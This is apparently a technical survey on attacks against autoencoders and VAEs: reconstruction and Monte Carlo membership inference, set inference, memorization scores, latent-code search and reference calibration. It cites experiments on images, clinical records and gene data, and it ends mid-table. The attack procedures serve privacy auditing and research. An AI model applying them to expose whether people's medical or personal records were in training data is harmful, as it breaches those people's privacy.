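# Adversarial attacks and privacy risks against autoencoders

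## How autoencoders work and what an attacker can reach

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder maps a record, such as a photograph or a row of hospital measurements, to a short list of numbers called the latent code. The decoder maps the code back to a record of the original kind. Because the code is much smaller than the input, the network can reconstruct its input accurately only by learning the regularities of its training data.

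Autoencoders need no labelled data, and many people use them to reduce the dimension of a dataset. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), they now also appear frequently as parts of larger systems. For example, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists one type, the variational autoencoder, as the dominant choice for image generators that work by diffusion, a method explained below.

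A trained autoencoder can reveal which records it learned from. An attacker can also make a small change to its input or latent code that spoils the output or turns it into something the attacker chose.

### From plain reconstruction to the variational autoencoder

Write $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder. Training adjusts the weights of both to make the reconstruction error small on average over the training set:

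$$\text{error}(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

For an image, the reconstruction error is the sum of squared differences between the input and output pixel values. A pixel value of 0.8 reconstructed as 0.7 adds 0.01 to the sum.

The plain loss does not constrain where the codes lie. An encoder can lower the error by placing the code for each training record far from the others, which leaves the decoder untrained on the space in between. The textbook calls such a latent space "fractured". In the medical-image experiments of *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026), an autoencoder with no penalty on its codes produced codes on a scale well above one.

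Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. For each coordinate of the code it gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training draws a random code $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and passes it to the decoder. The weights then move to maximize

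$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original record given the code, and $p(z)$ is a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. Kingma and Welling's version has $\beta=1$, which makes the expression a lower bound on the log-probability of $x$ under the model.

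The expectation on the left is the reconstruction term. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$, then $\log p(x|z)$ equals $-\lVert x-D(z)\rVert^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, so maximizing it means minimizing the squared error. The variance sets the balance between the two terms, as *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) makes explicit.

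The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for this record lies from the prior. With a Gaussian encoder each coordinate costs

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean to 3 raises it to 4.5, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 instead raises it to about 1.8. This discourages the encoder from placing records far from the origin or encoding them very precisely. As a result, codes for different records lie close together and overlap, and nearby codes come to decode to similar outputs.

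The reconstruction and KL terms conflict. An encoder that ignored its input would have a KL term of zero but carry no information, while one that stored every detail would have a large KL term. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, describe the usual effect of a larger $\beta$, which smooths the latent space but degrades the reconstructions.

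### Discrete tokenizers and latent diffusion models

A discrete tokenizer keeps the encoder and decoder but allows only a finite set of code vectors. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), the encoder produces a grid of vectors, and a lookup replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of $K$ entries. The stored code is the grid of entry numbers, or tokens. With $K=512$ each token takes 9 bits, so a 128 by 128 colour image, 393,216 bits in raw form, shrinks to a 32 by 32 grid of 9,216 bits. Choosing the nearest entry has no usable gradient, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, a method called the straight-through estimator. One further loss term pulls codebook entries towards the encoder's vectors, and another keeps those vectors close to their entries. The nearest-entry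 rule divides the latent space into cells. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small shift in an encoder vector changes its token only if the shift crosses a cell boundary.

A latent diffusion model generates an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained the autoencoder with losses for realism and pixel accuracy, plus a slight KL penalty or, in a variant, a codebook. They then encoded the training images, added random noise of varying strength to the codes, and trained a second network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise in latent space, removes it over many steps, and runs the decoder once. Developers can train the autoencoder once and build many generators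 on it. Personal data can therefore leave traces in both the autoencoder and the diffusion network, which may have quite different training sets.

Such reuse is common in 2026. *Visual Generation in the New Era* notes that the image generator Qwen-Image uses the autoencoder of another model, Wan-2.1, with a decoder fine-tuned for images that contain text. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) describes some newer designs that pair a frozen, pretrained encoder with a light decoder. In these designs, only the decoder learns from the developer's own images.

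### Following one image through the pipeline

A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold and keeps four numbers at each position, the code has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. An attacker may be able to reach the photograph at five points along its path.

- **Training data.** If the developer trained on this photograph, training adjusted the weights to rebuild it, and the decoder will tend to rebuild it more accurately than a photograph it never saw. Someone who can write to the training set can also plant records there.
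- **Input.** Whoever supplies the photograph controls its pixels and can add a pattern too faint to notice.
- **Code.** Between encoder and decoder the 16,384 numbers may sit on a disk or cross a network, where an interceptor can alter them.
- **Decoder weights.** Many developers publish them. With the weights an attacker can calculate, for any desired output, which way to push the code.
- **Output.** Every user sees it, and a patient user can collect thousands of outputs.

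In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues split a VAE in a similar way, with the encoder as a separate component. They sort attacks by whether they aim to break the model or steal confidential information.

An attacker who wants information studies the model without changing it. The basic attack is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. This can harm the person the record describes. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) observe in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* that if a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, proof of membership is close to a diagnosis. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) suggest in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models* that a regulator could also use the technique to investigate a company suspected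 of training on data it had no right to use.

An attacker who wants to corrupt the output tries to ruin or replace the reconstruction, which harms whoever relies on it. This attacker isn't trying to learn about the training set, so success is measured differently than in a privacy attack. The results of both kinds of attack depend heavily on how much of the system the attacker can see.

### Levels of access

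With white-box access, the attacker has all the parameters and can compute every intermediate value and gradient. With black-box access, the attacker gets only outputs. With gray-box access, the attacker has some of the parameters or some intermediate values, such as the latent code.

Researchers use terms for attackers with partial access loosely, so the label alone does not establish what an attack requires. Sun and colleagues describe a "partial black-box" attacker, who can see or set the latent code but not the weights. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, call their setting gray-box because the attacker can manipulate the model's inputs without relying on a particular architecture or set of weights. But their refinement of the attack computes gradients through the decoder, which requires the decoder's weights.

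Black-box access to an autoencoder also gives an attacker less information than black-box access to a classifier. A classifier returns confidence scores, which many membership attacks use directly, whereas a decoder returns only an image. Hilprecht and colleagues built two attacks, one that needs only samples from the generator and another that must be able to run the VAE on the record being tested.

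Hu and colleagues note that most membership attacks, including black-box ones, assume the attacker can get records from the same distribution as the training set. An attack that needs ten thousand similar medical scans is not easy to carry out, even if it doesn't need the model's weights.

Real products can mix these levels of access. Black Forest Labs (2025) released a new VAE with its FLUX.2 image generators. According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models*, the VAE is open source and defines the latent space that several FLUX.2 models share, while the Pro and Flex generators are closed, hosted services. An attacker targeting Pro therefore has white-box access to the autoencoder but only black-box access to the diffusion network.

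### Measuring a privacy leak

A membership attack usually gives each record a score, such as the negative of its reconstruction error, and labels the record a member if the score passes a threshold. Each threshold produces a true positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attack correctly identifies, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

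TPR at 1% FPR is a single point on the ROC curve. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members, then reports the share of members it correctly identifies, which would be 1% for random guessing.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) explains why this number is preferable by comparing two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but B is practically useless, while A exposes one user in a thousand.

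The gap appears in real measurements too. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tested a simple attack that treats records with a low loss as members. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but its advantage over guessing came almost entirely from recognizing non-members. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, only 48% were members.

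They recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. This practice has become common. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, relies on low-FPR figures and uses AUC as a supplement. Measuring TPR at such low FPRs requires a large test set. With 1,000 non-members, the threshold depends on only ten records at 1% FPR and a single record at 0.1%.

Neither metric measures what share of the candidates an attacker flags as members really are members, because that also depends on how rare members are. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 10% at 1% FPR. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, it correctly flags 10 of them and wrongly flags 99 non-members. If half the candidates are members, it correctly flags 500 and wrongly flags 50.

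### Perturbation budgets and the Jacobian

For attacks that corrupt the output, researchers fix how much the attacker may change and then measure the damage. This limit, the perturbation budget, is $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure its size. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) caps the change to each pixel value separately. Bhagwatkar and colleagues test at 2/255 and 4/255, which allow each value to move by up to two or four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), which Khan and Storkey use, caps the total length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

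Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. In the 512 by 512 photograph, with values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 4/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of about 13.9. A Euclidean budget of 1, spread evenly, would change each value by less than a third of 1/255. Budgets on the latent code need even more care, since a shift of 0.5 is large if codes have a typical size of one but trivial if they have a typical size of fifty.

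How far a small change carries depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that converts a small change in a network's input into the resulting change in its output. Consider a decoder with two code numbers and two output numbers:

$$D(z_1,z_2)=(10z_1,\;0.1z_2),\qquad J_D=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.01 along $z_1$ moves the output by 0.1, while the same step along $z_2$ moves it by 0.001. If the code moves around a circle of radius 1, the output traces an ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.1, which are the singular values of the Jacobian. An attacker who can change the code by only a fixed amount would make the whole change along $z_1$, where it has a hundred times the effect. In larger networks the most sensitive direction generally combines many coordinates, and the largest singular value gives the stretch along it.

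The product of the singular values is the factor by which the decoder changes area, or volume in higher dimensions. Here it is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so this measure doesn't show that the decoder stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other tenfold. Rao and colleagues use a volume measure of this type, restricted to the largest singular values, to study what latent diffusion models memorize.

If the encoder exactly inverts this decoder, its Jacobian shrinks $x_1$ tenfold and stretches $x_2$ tenfold. An attacker who shifts $x_2$ by 0.01 moves the code by 0.1, but the decoder shrinks that back to 0.01, so the reconstruction changes no more than the input did. A large change in the code therefore doesn't always damage the output. The effect on the reconstruction depends on the product of the two Jacobians, $J_DJ_E$, and in trained networks the encoder and decoder cancel only approximately.

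Real Jacobians are also very large. For the 512 by 512 photograph, the decoder's Jacobian has 786,432 rows and 16,384 columns, or close to 13 billion entries, and it changes from one code to the next. Rao and colleagues therefore estimate the largest singular values with a randomized method that doesn't require writing out the full matrix.

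## Membership inference from reconstruction error

An autoencoder usually reconstructs the records it was trained on a little more accurately than other records of the same kind. An attacker who can measure the difference can guess which records were in the training set. Hilprecht and colleagues used this idea to attack VAEs in 2019 and identified individual training images with 98.5% accuracy on one image dataset, though their models had small training sets. In tests from 2025 and 2026 on tabular and medical data, the weakest attacks did barely better than guessing, while the strongest identified more than a third of the patients in a cohort at a 1% false positive rate.

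### Why training records come back more accurately

Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on one batch of records. Part of the change captures patterns that all similar records share, such as the way handwritten strokes curve, which also reduces the error on new records. The rest fits details that only those particular records have. A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it keeps lowering its training error by fitting such details long after its error on new records has stopped falling.

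The gap between training and test reconstruction error depends on how densely the training data cover the range of possible records. In *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2021) generated about 164,000 small images of a J-shaped tile that varied in position, angle, size and colour. VAEs trained on a random half of these images showed virtually no gap between training and test error. With only 16,000 training images spread over the same range, a gap opened, and a three-layer network's reconstructions of some test images looked like neighbouring training images. When the researchers reduced the number of images but also narrowed the range to keep the density constant, the test results of the three-layer networks hardly changed.

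Contrary to what the researchers had expected, a heavier KL penalty did not prevent memorization. The three-layer networks memorized training data when the KL weight $\beta$ was large, and the gap between training and test data was smallest at $\beta=0.1$. The researchers were studying generalization and ran no attacks, but a developer who raises $\beta$ to protect the training data could be making it more exposed.

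An attacker can reliably identify individual training records from reconstruction error only if training lowers their error by a large amount compared with how much error normally varies between records. A plain dark image can have a lower error than a busy photograph even if only the photograph was in the training set. The attacker sees only the total error, so a lower average error on training data is not enough to identify individual members.

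### The reconstruction attack

The attack of Hilprecht and colleagues gives each candidate record $x$ a score in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on $x$ to get the mean and standard deviation of its code.
2. Draw $n$ random codes $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from that distribution.
3. Decode each code and measure the distance between the output and $x$.
4. Average the distances and put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score suggests membership.

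$$\hat f_{\text{rec}}(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert D(z_i)-x\rVert$$

Averaging the reconstruction error over repeated draws of a VAE's code matters because the code is random, and a single draw may decode well or badly by chance. Hilprecht and colleagues got good results with only 300 draws, though they used between 100,000 and a million in their main experiments.

The attacker then ranks the candidates by score. In a test with $2M$ candidates, half of them members, the attacker labels the $M$ highest-scoring candidates as members, and the accuracy is the share of those $M$ that really are members. An attacker who does not know how many candidates are members can use a fixed threshold instead, as *Privacy Preservation in Gen AI Applications* (2025) does in a small demonstration on a VAE trained on invented financial records. But choosing a good threshold requires some idea of the errors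 that non-members produce.

The attack needs no gradients, but the attacker must be able to run the encoder and decoder on a record of their choice. An attacker who has the decoder's weights but not the encoder can instead search the latent space for the code that best reconstructs the record.

### The Monte Carlo attack

Many organizations publish only synthetic records and keep the model private. For this case, Hilprecht and colleagues designed a second attack, which works on any generator that produces samples. It assumes that an overfitted generator will produce more samples close to its training records.

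The attacker collects $n$ generated samples $g_1,\dots,g_n$, chooses a distance measure $d$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and computes the share of samples that land within that radius of the candidate:

$$\hat f_{\text{MC}}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[d(g_i,x)\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As before, the attacker labels the candidates with the highest scores as members.

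The result depends heavily on $d$ and $\varepsilon$. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, so the researchers tried several ways of summarizing an image. The best was principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by its coordinates along the directions in which the dataset varies most. For images of digits, they kept 40 of these directions and measured the Euclidean distance between the resulting summaries.

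The attacker can set the radius $\varepsilon$ to a fixed percentile of all the distances between candidates and generated samples. With a median rule, the attacker instead sets it to the median of the distances from each candidate to its nearest generated sample. On a VAE trained on digits, the 1st percentile gave 58.5% accuracy in the set test described below, and the median rule gave 99.8%.

The median rule also simplifies the attack. Exactly half of the candidates have any generated sample inside the radius, so the attacker labels that half as members, regardless of how many samples each one has. This relies on half the candidates being members, which a real attacker would rarely know.

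The computing cost was small. With a million samples, an attack took about seven minutes on a rented machine that cost $0.90 an hour.

### Deciding about a whole set

Hilprecht and colleagues considered a regulator who asks about a collection of records rather than a single one. In set membership inference, the regulator gets two groups of $M$ records, one from the training data and one from elsewhere, and has to identify the training group. The regulator scores all $2M$ records, takes the $M$ highest, and picks the group that supplied more of them, which is the same as picking the group with the higher median score.

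Suppose three members of the training set have reconstruction errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30, and three non-members have errors of 0.15, 0.31 and 0.40. An attacker who labels the three records with the lowest errors as members gets two right and misses the member with an error of 0.30. A regulator who only has to decide which group was in the training data picks the correct one, because two of the three lowest errors belong to it. Comparing the median errors, 0.12 for members and 0.31 for non-members, gives the same answer.

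An attack that is weak on single records becomes almost certain to succeed when it compares a group of 100 members with a group of 100 non-members. If the scores carried no information, the number of members among the 100 highest-scoring records would vary around 50 with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An attack that gets 57% of single records right raises the average to 57, two standard deviations higher, so it should pick the members' group about 97% of the time. On a dataset of clothing images, Hilprecht and colleagues measured 56.9% accuracy for single records and 98.5% for sets.

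Unlike in a real investigation, the regulator in the set test knows in advance that one of the two groups came from the training data. The procedure always picks one group, even if neither was used for training. A suspected collection might also have low errors simply because its images are plainer than the comparison group's. Newer work on dataset inference uses a statistical test that can return no finding. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes how such tests combine weak signals from many records, and notes that their strength depends on the number of records available.

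### What the 2019 experiments found

Hilprecht and colleagues used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They trained each model on 10% of the training images (6,000 for MNIST) to provoke overfitting. They then tested how well each attack separated 100 members from 100 non-members, repeating the test 40 to 100 times per dataset.

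For comparison, they also attacked generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The table gives the accuracy of the reconstruction attack and of the Monte Carlo attack with PCA distance. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Dataset | Reconstruction on VAE, single | Reconstruction on VAE, set | Monte Carlo on VAE, single | Monte Carlo on VAE, set | Monte Carlo on GAN, set |
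|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.1% | 100% | 59.9% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 56.9% | 98.5% | 54.3% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 100% | 51.8% | 72.5% | 65.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the VAE's generated images were so blurry that the researchers could not make out any objects, and the Monte Carlo attack, which uses only those images, barely beat guessing on single records. The reconstruction attack on the same model was almost perfect. So a model can reveal which records it was trained on to anyone who can run it, even if its samples look nothing like the training data. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 1,200 epochs, compared with 300 for MNIST, which probably increased memorization.

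Hilprecht and colleagues recommended GANs as less vulnerable because their attacks had lower success rates against them. That holds for attackers who see only samples. When the researchers gave the attacker the discriminator of the CIFAR-10 GAN, an older attack that uses the discriminator's output reached 97.6% on single images. A developer can withhold the discriminator because it isn't needed to generate images, but the same is true of a VAE's encoder.

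### More data and more dropout

On MNIST the researchers also varied the size of the training set and the amount of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. The keep rate is the share of neurons left on. These are the accuracies against VAEs:

| Training images used | Keep rate | Reconstruction, single | Reconstruction, set | Monte Carlo, single | Monte Carlo, set |
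|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 70.1% | 100% | 59.9% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 62.2% | 100% | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| 40% | 90% | 57.4% | 98.5% | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 58.3% | 97.0% | 53.2% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 51.5% | 64.8% |

Quadrupling the training data from 10% to 40% of MNIST made the Monte Carlo attack almost ineffective. The reconstruction attack lost most of its advantage over random guessing on single records but still identified the right set 98.5% of the time. Lowering the keep rate from 90% to 50%, with the training set still at 10%, weakened the reconstruction attack more than the extra data did and the Monte Carlo attack slightly less. It also made the generated images blurrier. The largest training set tested had 24,000 images, so the experiments do not show how much data it would take for the set attack to fail. Results on images do not carry over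 to every kind of data, and on motion-sensor recordings the reconstruction attack nearly fails.

The balanced test also makes the attack look more effective than it would be if members were rare. Because the attacker labels exactly half the candidates as members, 70% accuracy on MNIST means correctly labeling 70 of the 100 members but mislabeling 30 of the 100 non-members. If only 1% of candidates were members, the same error rates would make about 2% of the member labels correct. For CIFAR-10, the same arithmetic gives a false positive rate of about 1.5%, which indicates a serious leak. For the other two datasets, the published accuracies do not show whether the attack could confidently identify even a few members.

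The true positive rate at a low false positive rate would answer that question. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) points out that this measure also fits the "reasonably likely" standard in European data protection law.

### Which records a VAE memorizes

Reconstruction error mixes up how hard a record is to rebuild with how much the model gained from seeing it. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, proposed a score for the gain alone. It compares the probability that the model assigns to record $x_i$ after training on the full dataset $\mathcal D$ with the probability it assigns after training on everything except $x_i$:

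$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid\mathcal D)-\log P(x_i\mid\mathcal D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

$P$ is an average over many training runs, because random starting weights alone can shift the result. A score of 0 means including the record made no difference, and a score of 10 means including it made the record $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more probable.

Retraining once for every record would take far too long, so Van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this ten times with new splits. Each record was in the training data for 90 of the 100 models, and the score compares those 90 with the other ten.

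On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, images to which the VAE gave a low probability were more likely to have high scores. But of the 5% of images with the highest scores, more than half had a probability in the same range as the central 90% of the dataset. The VAE gave these images typical probabilities only because it had trained on them. In one MNIST example, a digit had a log-probability of about −178 when left out of training, making it a far outlier, and −97 when included, about average for images of that digit. Some highly memorized photographs in CIFAR-10 also look ordinary to a person.

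Developers often check for overfitting by comparing training and test error, but this check can miss memorization. On MNIST, a lower learning rate eliminated the gap between the two errors, yet the highest memorization score was still about 80, compared with about 210 at the higher rate. At the higher rate, scores were already large before a gap appeared, so stopping training early would not have prevented memorization.

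Looking for near-copies of training images among generated samples didn't work much better. Van den Burg and Williams compared each training image's distance to the nearest generated sample with its distance to the nearest validation image, and found no strong correlation between the ratio of these distances and their memorization score. The Monte Carlo attack also relies on closeness to generated samples, so its failure is weak evidence that a model has memorized nothing.

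An attacker can't compute the score directly, since it requires the training data and a hundred training runs. It is more useful to a developer who wants to find the records most at risk. If training satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, which means that one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, no record can score above $\varepsilon$. But a low maximum score does not prove that training is differentially private.

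### Tests since 2025

Most recent tests involve synthetic tables and medical records, and give the attacker only the released data, sometimes with a reference sample of real records from the same population. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a library of such attacks against nine generators on 48 public datasets and kept the best result each time. For TVAE, a VAE adapted to tables, the best attack averaged an AUC of 0.551 and a TPR of 4.4% at 1% FPR. These figures are probably a little too high, because when many attacks are tried, noise alone will lift the best one above chance. Smaller training sets tended to leak more, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

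The Monte Carlo attack no longer compares especially well with other attacks. In that benchmark its average rank by AUC was eighth out of ten. In a related benchmark with 57 datasets, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, ranked it sixth among eight individual attacks. No attack won consistently, and the most successful had the highest AUC in only 16% of cases. Combining several attacks by averaging or majority vote ranked better on average than any single attack, so an audit that runs only the Monte Carlo attack will tend to understate the leak.

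In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) attacked several generators of intensive-care records, including a VAE called KoVAE. Every attack performed at chance against generators trained on more than about 500 records. Some attacks succeeded against generators trained on fewer records, and attackers did about as well with reference data from other hospitals as with data from the same source.

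This result calls for caution. The researchers excluded attacks that use the model itself, so they did not test the reconstruction attack. They judged success mainly by AUC, which can hide a few badly exposed patients. When they checked their attacks by giving them the real training records instead of synthetic ones, two still failed on time series once there were more than 250 records. Most of the others passed this check, so weak attacks explain only part of the finding.

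*Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger leak. The attacks targeted a conditional VAE, which also receives a label such as the type of cancer, and used data on the activity of 978 genes in each patient. The basic attack compares a candidate's distance to the nearest synthetic patient with the candidate's distance to the nearest patient in a reference group. It reached an AUC of 0.825 and a TPR of 38.4% at 1% FPR on a cohort of 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer, and 0.717 and 20.0% on 1,089 breast cancer patients.

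They also adapted the reconstruction attack to an attacker who has no access to the model. The attacker trains a substitute VAE on the released synthetic patients, then scores each candidate by the substitute's error on the 10% of genes it reconstructs worst. In the larger cohort, this attack had a lower AUC (0.806) than the basic attack but a higher TPR (41.7%). Keeping the model private therefore did not stop an attack based on reconstruction error.

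Their strongest attack first removed the 100 directions along which the gene data vary most. These mainly reflect cancer type and other broad patterns, which the VAE reproduces for everyone, and what remains is more specific to each patient. The TPR at 1% FPR rose to 59.7%, but this result comes from a single run under a simpler protocol, and Tucker and colleagues say it needs confirmation. For the basic attack, they trained extra VAEs on random halves of the cohort to learn how scores differ between members and non-members. An outsider would need similar patient data and would have to know the type of model to do the same.

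The VAEs trained on halves of the larger cohort each had about 2,160 patients in their training data, well over the 500 at which the attacks on hospital records stopped working. The two audits used different models and protocols, so the comparison is loose, but the data may explain much of the difference. In the hospital records, 40 PCA directions captured about 99% of the variation, whereas in the gene data the top 100 captured 91%. Patients whose data vary in more ways lie further apart, and Bozkurt and colleagues saw VAEs memorize in this kind of sparse setting. If sparsity does explain the difference, no fixed number of training records is safe for every kind of data.

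The attack's success also depends on what other data the attacker has. The breast cancer cohort had no separate reference group, and removing the top directions there did not improve the attack. Tucker and colleagues conclude that a synthetic dataset that passes an audit today may become easier to attack as public collections of gene data grow.

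## What access to the parameters reveals about the training data

The Monte Carlo attack needs only samples from a model, while the reconstruction attack has to run both the encoder and the decoder. Many attackers have an intermediate level of access, such as a service that accepts latent codes or a downloaded decoder. More access usually makes membership inference easier. In one comparison on celebrity photographs, the attack AUC against a VAE was 0.54 with samples only and 0.94 with the decoder's weights.

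The weights help mainly because they let the attacker measure the reconstruction error accurately. Researchers disagree about whether the weights reveal anything more. An attacker who can run a heavily overfitted autoencoder many times can recover whole training images without the weights.

### Samples and discriminators

Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) published the first membership attacks on generative models in *LOGAN*. Their weaker attacker has only samples from the target model, trains a new GAN on them and keeps its discriminator. As in the Monte Carlo attack, an overfitted target produces samples close to its training records, so the new discriminator tends to score those records above others of the same kind. The attacker scores every candidate and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set, which the attacker has to know.

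Hayes and colleagues' stronger attacker skips this work and uses the target's own discriminator, which was trained on the real records. They call this white-box access, although the attack does not use the generator's weights. The table gives the best accuracy in each setting, meaning the share of the $n$ records labelled as members that really were members.

| Attacker has | Faces (LFW) | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
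|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Samples, and the membership of 30% of the records | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| The target's discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The sample-only attack takes about 42 minutes on one graphics card, but it uses 1.6 million samples. Hayes and colleagues estimated that these would cost $2,352 at the price Google then charged for queries to its image service.

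Two of the three target models use an autoencoder. One, DCGAN+VAE, trains a VAE and a GAN together, with a single network serving as both decoder and generator. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator attack on this model stayed between 10% and 20% accuracy for the first 250 passes through the training data, then climbed to 80% by pass 400. The sample-only attack reached 20%. In the other model, BEGAN, the discriminator is an autoencoder, and its loss depends on how well it reconstructs real and generated images. BEGAN overfitted less, and the discriminator attack reached 62% on faces and 19% on CIFAR-10.

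The perfect scores in *LOGAN* are therefore weak evidence of the risk of releasing only an encoder and a decoder. But developers often train the autoencoders in latent diffusion models against a discriminator too, so publishing a full training checkpoint may give attackers its most revealing part, the discriminator.

### Searching for the closest code

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) compared several levels of access directly in *GAN-Leaks*. At each level the attacker looks for the output of the decoder that lies closest to the candidate record $x$, and treats a small remaining distance as a sign of membership. An attacker with samples only collects 20,000 of them and takes the nearest. An attacker who can choose latent codes searches for the best one:

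$$z^*=\arg\min_z L(x,D(z))$$

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the distance between the output and $x$ with respect to the code, which gives the direction of steepest improvement at every step. Without them, the attacker has to change the code by trial and check whether the output moves closer to $x$.

For images, the distance $L$ is the sum of three terms. The largest is the squared difference between pixels. The next is a perceptual distance, which compares features that a pretrained image network extracts from the two pictures. The last is a small penalty, $(\lVert z\rVert^2-d)^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the code $z$. The squared length of a code drawn from a standard Gaussian prior averages $d$, so the penalty keeps the search among codes like those the decoder was trained on.

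Such a search can get stuck at a poor solution, so Chen and colleagues ran it from two starting points, the average code and the code of the nearest sample, and kept the better result. As a check, they searched for images that the generators had produced, so an exact match was known to exist for each. The search found a near-perfect match for more than 99% of them.

### Calibration against a reference model

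Like the averaged reconstruction error, the raw distance tends to be lower for plain images, whether or not they are members. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a reference model on similar but separate data, running the same search on it, and subtracting the result:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x)=L(x,\text{target})-L(x,\text{reference})$$

Suppose a dark photograph has an error of 0.02 on both the target and reference models, while a busy street scene has an error of 0.10 on the target and 0.15 on the reference. Based on raw error, the dark photograph is the more likely member. After calibration, the dark photograph scores 0 and the street scene scores −0.05, so the street scene is the better guess.

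An attacker with the weights also knows the target's architecture and can build a matching reference model. For attackers without the weights, Chen and colleagues used a reference model with a different design, trained on a different set of faces. Calibration helped most when the attacker had the weights. Against VAEGAN, another model that trains a VAE and a GAN together, it raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 for an attacker with the weights, but only from 0.58 to 0.59 for one without them who could choose the input codes.

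### The gain at each level

The table shows the AUC of attacks on models trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs. Only VAE and VAEGAN contain an encoder. The last row covers the attackers with the most access, who have the discriminator of a GAN or both the encoder and decoder of the VAE. The figures in that row come from the earlier attacks of Hayes and colleagues and of Hilprecht and colleagues, without calibration.

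| Attacker has | VAE | VAEGAN | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
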